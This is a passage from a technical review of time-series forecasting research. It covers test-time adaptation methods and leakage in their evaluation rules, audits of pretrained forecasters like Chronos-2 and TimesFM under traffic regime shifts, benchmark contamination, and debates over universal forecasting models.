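Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, asked whether this is the best use of the new values. The same 96 values are also part of the last window's input, so a frozen forecaster can predict the remaining 96 steps directly from that newer window, without further training. They compared the two forecasts on the steps they share. Across several datasets, horizons and forecasters, the revised forecast was generally worse than the direct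 one. Forecasts from windows in the middle of the batch, which contain fewer new values, often did as well as the revised forecast or better.

Someone who needs a forecast now should therefore first run the model on the latest data. This takes no extra work and avoids the risk of a bad update.

With the usual scores, part of TAFAS's measured gain over the frozen forecaster can come from revising forecasts later rather than from forecasting better. When TAFAS revises the second half of a forecast, its score includes the revision, which can come up to a day after the original forecast. The frozen forecaster's score uses the original forecast throughout.

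### Updating only on matured outcomes

Wang and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a method may train on a batch only after every value in all of its forecast periods has arrived. For hourly data with a daily cycle, a batch contains 25 windows. With a horizon of 720 hours, the last value arrives $25 + 720 - 1 = 744$ hours, or 31 days, after the start of the batch.

Their own method, Frequency-Aware Calibration (FAC), corrects the waves that make up a signal. It converts a window $x$ into its wave components $\mathcal{X}$ with a Fourier transform, multiplies each component by a learned number from $W$, adds another from $B$, and converts the result back:

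$$x' = x + \tanh(\alpha)\,\mathrm{iFFT}(\mathcal{X} \odot W + B)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies component by component, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the whole correction. For example, suppose the daily wave in a forecast is too weak. If $\tanh(\alpha)W$ is 0.1 for that component and 0 for the others, and $B$ is zero, the correction strengthens the daily wave by 10% and leaves the others unchanged. FAC uses 2,758 parameters for a 96-step forecast of the seven series in one test dataset, compared with 130,382 for TAFAS.

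The next table gives mean squared errors under the strict rule. The ETT datasets contain readings from electricity transformers, recorded hourly in ETTh1 and ETTh2 and every 15 minutes in ETTm1. DLinear is a simple linear model, and PatchTST is a Transformer.

| Forecaster and data | Horizon | Frozen | TAFAS | PETSA | FAC | Gain from FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear, ETTh1 | 96 | 0.4695 | 0.4617 | 0.4613 | 0.4554 | 3.0% |
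| DLinear, ETTh2 | 96 | 0.2323 | 0.2308 | 0.2312 | 0.2288 | 1.5% |
| iTransformer, ETTm1 | 96 | 0.3823 | 0.3680 | 0.3700 | 0.3459 | 9.5% |
| PatchTST, ETTm1 | 96 | 0.4041 | 0.3826 | 0.3817 | 0.3530 | 12.6% |
| PatchTST, ETTh1 | 720 | 0.7112 | 0.6807 | 0.7019 | 0.7096 | 0.2% |
| iTransformer, exchange rates | 336 | 0.3157 | 0.3014 | 0.3105 | 0.2983 | 5.5% |

All three methods generally improved on the frozen forecaster, so matured outcomes are useful despite their age. At 96 steps, FAC improved the five forecasters tested by 1.8% to 3.0% on ETTh1 and by 4% to 13% on ETTm1. Both datasets record the same transformer going through the same changes. The gains may be larger on ETTm1 because outcomes mature sooner, since 96 steps cover one day in ETTm1 and four days in ETTh1. Another possible reason is that a frozen forecaster with 96 past steps receives only one day of ETTm1 data, which leaves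 more for an adapter to correct.

Giving up the early, partial outcomes usually has little effect on accuracy. On ETTh1 at 96 steps, TAFAS with DLinear had an error of 0.4618 under its original rule and 0.4617 under the strict one. The effect was larger for exchange rates at 336 steps, where the error with PatchTST rose from 0.2807 to 0.3048, still below the frozen model's 0.3382. Exchange rates are the least stable of these series by a standard statistical test, so the delay may matter most where drift is strongest. But the original rule also counts revised forecasts, which may explain part of the difference.

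### Leaks and unstable updates in newer methods

COSA, a 2026 method, trains on all the outcomes of a batch as soon as it has forecast that batch. With a horizon of 96, 95 of the 96 steps in the first forecast of the next batch were already in the targets of that update. This is the same leak as in the early online tests.

Jeon and colleagues measured how much such a rule can improve results. Their adapter, DBCM, shares most of its correction across the series forecast together, because they found that the errors of frozen forecasters often follow a common pattern. They ran it under TAFAS's rule, which uses only values that have arrived, and again under COSA's. For exchange rates at 720 steps with iTransformer, DBCM lowered the frozen model's error from 0.943 to 0.818 under TAFAS's rule and to 0.598 under COSA's, reductions of 13% and 37%. Wang and colleagues left out this horizon for exchange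 rates because the test data would end before the complete outcomes arrived.

The effect on averages was smaller. Over all 24 combinations of dataset and horizon, the average gain rose from 6.6% to 8.9% with iTransformer and from 7.3% to 7.7% with DLinear. With both forecasters, DBCM did worse under COSA's rule in most combinations, including 17 of the 24 with DLinear. One possible reason is that TAFAS's rule also counts revised forecasts. Exchange rates at 720 steps account for the whole rise in the average gain, so a leak can produce the most impressive result without improving most of the others.

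DynaTTA shows the opposite danger. In tests by Jeon and colleagues, it raised iTransformer's average error from 0.369 to 0.498, and more than doubled it on ETTm1 at 96 steps. Jeon and colleagues took DynaTTA's 15 settings from the COSA paper and report problems reproducing results with the official code, so better settings might change these results. Anyone forecasting a real series would also face the problem of choosing settings.

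The largest gains came from correcting pretrained forecasters that did badly on a dataset. On ETTm1 at 96 steps, the adapter DBCM reduced the error of the pretrained model Chronos from 1.517 to 0.386. DLinear, trained on the dataset's own past and never updated, had an error of 0.371. DBCM therefore provided most of the improvement that ordinary training on the series would have given.

### TTFBench: shifts added to the test data

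Jeon and colleagues argue that the standard datasets contain only mild shifts and may therefore understate the value of adaptation. They also used TTFBench, which alters only the test data, adding trends that change from segment to segment, seasonal waves, sudden regime changes and random noise. The table gives average errors over six datasets and four horizons.

| Forecaster | Original data, frozen | Original data, DBCM | Added shifts, frozen | Added shifts, TAFAS | Added shifts, DBCM |
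|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.369 | 0.344 | 0.410 | 0.390 | 0.395 |
| DLinear | 0.366 | 0.339 | 0.407 | 0.389 | 0.383 |
| FreTS | 0.359 | 0.334 | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.378 |

Adaptation still helped, but the relative gains were smaller than on the original data. DBCM's gain fell from 6.6% to 3.7% with iTransformer, from 7.3% to 6.0% with DLinear and from 6.8% to 5.4% with FreTS, a network that works on frequencies. The adapted models were also less accurate on the data with added shifts than the frozen models were on the original data. Part of the extra error is random noise that no method could predict. Even so, the results do not support the expectation that these adapters help more as the shift grows.

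As in the rotation tests, the researcher chooses the shifts, and adaptation can do well if each shift lasts long enough for an update to help. Jeon and colleagues used one randomly generated version of the benchmark.

For iTransformer, TAFAS has a lower average error than DBCM, mainly because of a single result, the 720-step exchange-rate forecast, where TAFAS had an error of 0.905 and DBCM 1.121. But DBCM has the better average rank, 1.42 against 2.08.

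### Whether gains of a few percent survive

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026), in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, trained about 5,000 networks to compare eight forecasting models on 14 datasets. They found that slight changes to the set-up or the measure of error can overturn the ranking. An earlier version of the study, *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2025), covers five models and gives several examples:

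- **Datasets.** Averaged over all 14 datasets, iTransformer had an error of 0.57 and the next-best model 0.71. Without one dataset of brain signals, the errors of iTransformer and three competitors lay between 0.48 and 0.51.
- **Horizons.** On six datasets, dropping the 96-step or the 192-step forecasts made a model called TimeXer the winner. Dropping the 336-step forecasts put DLinear first, and dropping the 720-step forecasts put iTransformer first.
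- **Tuning.** Searching for better settings lowered DLinear's error on weather data at 96 steps from 0.198 to 0.168, or 15%.

Brigato and colleagues also built a new model from parts of two existing ones. It had the best average rank of six models, but a statistical test across the 14 datasets found no evidence that any of the six differed (p = 0.95). In *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) criticise ranking forecasting models by small reductions in average error on a few standard datasets.

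Such changes can reverse differences about as large as the gains from adapters. Jeon and colleagues report average error reductions of 6.2% for DBCM, 4.1% for TAFAS and 2.6% for PETSA across 144 combinations of forecaster, dataset and horizon. Set-up alone can change the error by a similar amount. On ETTh1 at 96 steps, the frozen DLinear model had an error of 0.4695 in Wang and colleagues' study and 0.4510 in Jeon and colleagues' study, a gap of 4%. FAC reduced the frozen model's error by 3% on the same task.

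Comparing an adapter with its frozen forecaster is still sounder than comparing two forecasters, because the adapter and the frozen forecaster share the same trained network and test data. DBCM lowered iTransformer's error in all 24 combinations. The finding that careful updating helps a little on these datasets is therefore fairly reliable. The ranking of the adapters is less reliable, since FAC did best in most of the tests by Wang and colleagues, but TAFAS clearly beat it with PatchTST on ETTh1 at 720 steps.

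Some of the gain from updating may make up for an input window that was too short. The studies by Wang and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues fixed the input at 96 past steps, whereas Brigato and colleagues searched between 96 and 512. For weather forecasts 96 steps ahead, Jeon and colleagues' frozen DLinear had an error of 0.194, which DBCM lowered to 0.173. Brigato and colleagues' tuned DLinear reached 0.168 with no adaptation. Neither adapter study tested whether updating still helps after such tuning.

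The test periods are also short. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026) describes the standard split of the ETT data as 12 months for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing, so thousands of overlapping test windows can come from a single season. A 720-hour forecast covers 30 days, so the ETTh1 score at that length is based on only about four independent tests of whether an update helped.

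## Audits of pretrained forecasters on known changes of regime

A pretrained forecaster predicts a new series from its recent history, without training on it. *CLOUDADV* (2026), which uses such a model to choose the size of cloud servers, explains that this might help under drift because the model has no parameters fitted to the series that could go out of date. However, the model's fixed weights still determine how it continues a given history, and that continuation can be wrong when the series changes its pattern. An audit can test for this by splitting data at a known change, such as from weekdays to weekends, and comparing the errors on each side.

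### Nine shifts in road traffic

Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, audited Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM 2.5 on three traffic datasets. METR-LA and PEMS-BAY record speeds in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area every 5 minutes, and LargeST-SD counts vehicles in San Diego every 15 minutes. They kept both models frozen and used each sensor's last 512 readings to forecast the next 12.

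For each dataset, they compared weekdays with weekends, rush hours with the rest of the day, and one geographical cluster of sensors with all the others. They measured each shift as the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of raw readings. The table gives this distance and the percentage change in average absolute error. Distances are comparable only within a dataset.

| Dataset | Shift | Distance | Chronos-2 | TimesFM |
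|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Weekends | 4.3 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| METR-LA | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3 | −35.5 |
| METR-LA | Other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7 | +20.6 |
| PEMS-BAY | Weekends | 4.2 | −51.4 | −48.1 |
| PEMS-BAY | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9 | −54.7 |
| PEMS-BAY | Other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9 | −20.1 |
| LargeST-SD | Weekends | 55.1 | +28.6 | +8.4 |
| LargeST-SD | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7 | −35.2 |
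| LargeST-SD | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1 | −25.7 |

Both models held steady or improved in seven of the nine settings, or in six with a different clustering of the San Diego sensors. The worst failure over time, San Diego weekends, had the smallest distance in its dataset. The largest distances were all in off-peak hours, when both models improved.

### How a change of level or scale passes through

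Both models use instance normalisation. As in RevIN, the network $f$ receives a rescaled window $\tilde{x}$, and the forecast is $\hat{y} = \sigma_x f(\tilde{x}) + \mu_x$. Bishi and colleagues use this to prove that a change of level or scale passes straight through to the forecast. Multiply every value in the window by $a > 0$ and add $b$. The mean becomes $a\mu_x + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma_x$, so $\tilde{x}$ stays the same. The new forecast is therefore

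$$a\sigma_x f(\tilde{x}) + a\mu_x + b = a\hat{y} + b$$

The forecast undergoes the same change as the input. This property is called affine equivariance.

Suppose a sensor counts 100, 120 and 140 vehicles, and the model forecasts 160 when the true value is 170, an error of 10. If every count rises by 1,000, the forecast becomes 1,160 and the true value 1,170, so the error is still 10 even though the distance between the raw distributions is 1,000. If every count halves, the forecast becomes 80 and the true value 85, so the error falls to 5 even though the distance is again large.

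Bishi and colleagues tested whether the released models' forecasts scale and shift with their inputs. Doubling every value in a real window exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts. Adding 1,000 to every value changed its error by 0.78%, which they attribute to low-precision arithmetic. TimesFM's deviations were negligible.

The proof holds only if the same change affects both the input window and the outcome. It does not cover a change that happens between them, or one that alters the shape of the series. When home batteries raised Australian demand during the day and lowered it in the evening, no single $a$ and $b$ could describe the difference.

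### Measured shift and harm

Across the nine settings, the rank correlation between distance and change in error was −0.47 (p = 0.20). Two other measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and the difference in means, gave correlations of −0.25 and −0.41. With nine settings, a correlation must reach about 0.7 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The results are evidence against a strong positive relation, but they do not establish a negative one.

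Part of the negative correlation comes from how the audit measures harm. Quieter traffic gives smaller absolute errors, so the audit counts San Diego's off-peak hours as an improvement of a third, although Chronos-2's percentage error there rose by 63%. Some regimes are also easier for any method. On PEMS-BAY, a historical average had an error of 1.71 at weekends and 2.63 on the whole test set. When Bishi and colleagues measured loss of skill relative to the historical average, the correlation was +0.02. San Diego weekends still showed the largest loss of skill, but the Los Angeles sensors no longer counted as a failure.

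Wasserstein distance may be more useful for comparing separate datasets than for monitoring a single deployment. Bishi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that found a correlation above 0.60 between this distance and the loss of pretrained forecasters across datasets. Within a single deployment, the distance mostly reflects changes of level that the model removes.

Bishi and colleagues registered five predictions in June 2026 and revised one in July, before they trained the adapter it concerned. Of the five, one partly held, two failed and two were not tested. None concerned the link they found between distance and error, so that finding is exploratory.

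### San Diego weekends and the attempts at repair

The weekend failure occurred almost entirely on Saturdays. Chronos-2's error rose by 67% on Saturdays and 2% on Sundays, while TimesFM's rose by 34% on Saturdays and fell by 10% on Sundays. The length of the input window probably explains this. In San Diego, 512 readings cover 128 hours, so a forecast made at noon on Saturday uses data from 4 a.m. on Monday onwards and none from the previous weekend. A forecast made at noon on Sunday uses data from all of Saturday. Bishi and colleagues found that windows of 48 and 24 hours did not fix the failure, but they report no test of a window longer than a week.

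The weekend was also the only shift that substantially changed the ranking of the models. The historical average, with an error of 21.57 vehicles per 15 minutes, moved ahead of both pretrained models. When Bishi and colleagues resampled the calendar days, the 95% interval for the rise in error was 13% to 45% for Chronos-2 and −2% to 20% for TimesFM, so only the rise for Chronos-2 is clearly distinct from chance.

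They then tried several repairs. One was an adapter that takes one gradient step on each input window without using future values. Others involved retraining Graph WaveNet, a network that learns how traffic at one sensor affects traffic at the others. The table gives errors on San Diego weekends.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2, frozen | 26.14 |
| Chronos-2 with the adapter | 27.80 |
| TimesFM, frozen | 23.82 |
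| Model chosen by timestamp | 21.57 |
| Graph WaveNet, all weekday data | 24.67 |
| Graph WaveNet, weekday sample the size of the weekend data | 29.27 |
| Graph WaveNet, weekend data only | 15.60 |
| Graph WaveNet, random sample of all days, same size | 15.35 |

The adapter lowered the loss on weekday validation data by 13.1% but raised it by 8.3% at weekends, so anyone validating only on the familiar regime would have adopted a change that made forecasts worse on the unfamiliar one.

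The networks in the last three rows trained on equal amounts of data. Those trained on some weekends had about half the error of the one trained only on weekdays, so the difference came from exposure to the regime. Instance normalisation did not replace training on weekends. Adding it to Graph WaveNet narrowed the gap between weekday and weekend error from 43% to 26%, but the weekend error was 27.85.

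Choosing the model by timestamp worked because weekends are known in advance. The rule used the historical average on weekends, so its weekend error is the same as the historical average's. Its error over the whole test period was 20.46, lower than that of either pretrained model but higher than the 18.50 of Graph WaveNet with ordinary training.

These repairs rely on weekends recurring. Any year of data contains 52 of them, so one can validate a model on past weekends before the next one. A training set that ended before households bought batteries could not have included noons when home batteries were widespread, and no timestamp would have indicated which model to use.

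### Transitions hidden by averages

In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined forecasts at the moment of change. They tested two older Chronos models and a pretrained forecaster called Moirai on congestion-prone sensors from METR-LA and PEMS-BAY. They sorted the forecasts by whether traffic speeds over the forecast period stayed above 55 mph, stayed below 25 mph, or did neither, which they call a transition.

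On PEMS-BAY, the average error of one-hour-ahead forecasts was about 3 mph overall and 11 mph in transitions. The models' 90% prediction intervals contained the true speed in only 55% to 72% of transitions. A road near capacity usually either keeps moving at about 65 mph or drops to about 15 mph, but the models centred their intervals between 30 and 45 mph, speeds that rarely last. Widening the intervals as errors came in raised the weakest model's coverage only from 54.9% to 56.1%.

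A baseline that draws outcomes from each sensor's own history at similar speeds covered 82% of transitions. But its overall error on METR-LA was 12.9 mph, against about 6 for the pretrained models. On PEMS-BAY the errors were nearly the same (3.11 against 3.04 to 3.09). Mixing draws from this history into the weakest model's forecasts raised their coverage to 71.2%.

The low coverage is partly due to selecting breakdowns after the fact. If a road has a 5% chance of breaking down, a correct 90% interval may leave breakdowns out, so coverage will be poor in a test on breakdowns alone. The historical baseline was subject to the same selection but did better.

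Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) argue in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* for tests built around structured events of this kind, because most robustness tests only add random noise or remove values.

### Cloud workloads and newer models

Some earlier pretrained forecasters failed even on regular patterns. *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (Toner, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on requests to four Huawei data centres. A baseline that repeats the last day beat all six on every dataset at every horizon. For forecasts 96 steps ahead at one data centre, the baseline's scaled error was 1.40, against 4.34 for Chronos and 5.06 for TimesFM. VisionTS was the best of the six, mainly because its forecasts were close to the baseline's. On one dataset, the median correlation between the two was 0.9992. Moirai's forecasts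 could change from reasonable to erratic when the input window moved by one step.

These were early models, and the Chronos and Moirai versions were small. In *CloudCons* (2026), a test on cloud workloads, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 beat both statistical methods and networks trained on the target data, although one trained network came close in one scenario. The datasets differ, so better models may not fully explain the reversal, but the 2025 result is a poor guide to current models.

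In *Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting*, Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues (2026) found that Chronos-2, without further training, matched or beat specialised networks on most of ten transport datasets. On highway speeds 45 minutes ahead, its error was 2.90 mph, against 3.57 for the best specialised network. The exception was METR-LA, where its error one hour ahead was 4.72, against 3.60 for a specialised network and 4.19 for a historical average.

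In one test, a pretrained forecaster given a full week of history beat DCRNN, a network trained on the PEMS-BAY dataset, when predicting that dataset one hour ahead, with an error of 1.95 against 2.07. Bishi and colleagues gave the same model 43 hours of history, and it did worse than DCRNN, with an error of 1.84 against 1.61 averaged over the hour. The difference fits the idea that a forecaster with no training on a series needs a window long enough to include the regime it must predict.

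### Test data in the training set

The same public dataset can appear in both a model's pretraining data and its tests. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 datasets through 22 pretrained forecasters and found that 94% had been used to train at least one of them. Two models were pretrained on a well-known dataset of Australian electricity demand, while two others used it to test performance on unseen series. Another dataset in the same archive was part of the electricity dataset, divided by 1,000 and given a different name.

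A model can also learn about the test period without training on the test series. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network trained only on other transport series forecast Madrid's metro ridership in 2024. Its average error was 439 when the training series ended before the test period. The error fell to 248 when they ran through the test period, because bus and train ridership reflected the same events.

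Meyer and colleagues then tested whether such a signal persists in more varied data. They trained small networks on 484 series, seven of them stock indices, and forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. Networks whose stock data ran to the end of 2020 had an average error of 190 up to 1 May, against 217 for networks whose stock data stopped before the pandemic. After that, the errors were almost identical. A model pretrained on data from after a known break may already have learned the shape of that break, in which case a good forecast of it is no evidence of how the model would handle the next one.

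The size of the effect in large models remains uncertain. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites an estimate that a 0.1% overlap can change the mean percentage error by 8 to 29 points, and it tests the newer TimesFM-3 on simulated series to avoid the problem. Meyer and colleagues say that researchers have shown a significant effect only in isolated cases.

Detecting contamination from a model's behaviour is difficult. In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on 137 datasets, on the theory that a model needs less adjustment to data it has already been trained on. Their best detector scored 0.125 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On 50 datasets compiled after the models' release, it judged 97% of the cases uncontaminated. Those datasets were assumed to be clean, so this result shows only that the detector rarely raises false alarms.

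For the traffic audit, Bishi and colleagues note that Moirai's public pretraining data include PEMS-BAY and LargeST, while the pretraining data for Chronos-2 and TimesFM are not public. They compare two parts of the same dataset, so prior exposure should help on both parts, but the weekend failure still appeared.

### Forecasts made before the outcomes exist

Live benchmarks avoid leakage by collecting forecasts before the outcomes occur. In *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026), eleven models forecast activity such as new issues and code changes in 400 popular GitHub projects. By 12 February 2026, the four pretrained forecasters held the top four places. TimesFM's median scaled error was 0.61, compared with 1.27 for the best of the seven simpler methods. Leakage cannot explain this lead, but the daily and weekly tests had begun only in January, and the comparison included no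 network trained on the GitHub data.

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 17 datasets in 11 fields, from river flow to cryptocurrency prices. Pretrained forecasters again did well on future data, but they ranked differently than on fixed benchmarks. The models that lead on a fixed benchmark such as GIFT-Eval may therefore not be the best choice in use. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that, on GIFT-Eval, three pretrained models beat every statistical and neural baseline listed. *TS-Arena* (2025) has run over 5,000 such rounds on 186 energy series. Energy is a promising field for measuring long-term drift if the rounds continue for years.

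### Are universal forecasters a category error?

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a single model cannot work for all time series the way one can for all language. Photographs share regularities, such as that a cat remains a cat when it moves across the picture. Time series share only a format, a list of times and values. Multiplying stock returns by a constant may be harmless, but doing the same to a heart trace can hide a disease. According to their theorem, no transformation preserves meaning in every field, so a universal model has no shared structure to make learning easier.

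The theorem rules out structure that holds exactly and everywhere, but a forecaster can benefit from regularities that hold approximately in most fields, such as daily cycles. Instance normalisation likewise assumes that rescaling usually does no harm. Dai and colleagues accept that broad pretraining is useful, especially for series with little history, and support large models for related fields such as traffic and energy.

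Another argument is that the same numbers can have different futures. The example given is the history 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which could be a share price trending upward or a machine approaching a set point of 10. The formula given for the machine makes each step smaller than the last, so it cannot produce this exact history, though measurement noise could make the two look alike. The same difficulty underlies the earlier result that one past can precede two opposite futures.

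They also point out that a model that receives only past values cannot foresee an outside intervention, such as a new policy, and must make some error when one occurs. This limit also applies to a model trained on a single series, so it is a reason to give forecasters more information, as the timestamp rule did in San Diego, rather than to avoid training on many fields.

Dai and colleagues attribute much of the success of pretrained forecasters on benchmarks to memorisation and leaked test data. The live results partly address this criticism, because the outcomes did not exist when the models made their forecasts. However, these results do not show whether the models adapt well after a break.

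Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in a second paper titled *Position*, argue against universal network designs because of limits in the data. Their error bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the length of time observed, so sampling the same year more often adds little. They recommend models for specific fields, or methods that learn how to adapt. The San Diego results fit the first recommendation, since networks trained on local data beat both pretrained models, but the results on most of the ten transport datasets do not.

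To measure adaptation directly, Dai and colleagues propose time to recovery. If a break occurs at time $t_I$ and $E(t)$ is the error at time $t$, it is

$$\text{TTR} = \min\{k \ge 1 : E(t_I + k) \le E_{baseline}\}$$

where $E_{baseline}$ is the average error in a stable period before the break. If the baseline is 10 and the errors after the break are 30, 24, 9 and 26, the time to recovery is 3, although the fourth error shows that the model has not recovered. Requiring the average over a day or a week to return to the baseline would be safer. The measure also needs an error that does not depend on the level of the series, or a break that halves demand could look like an instant recovery.
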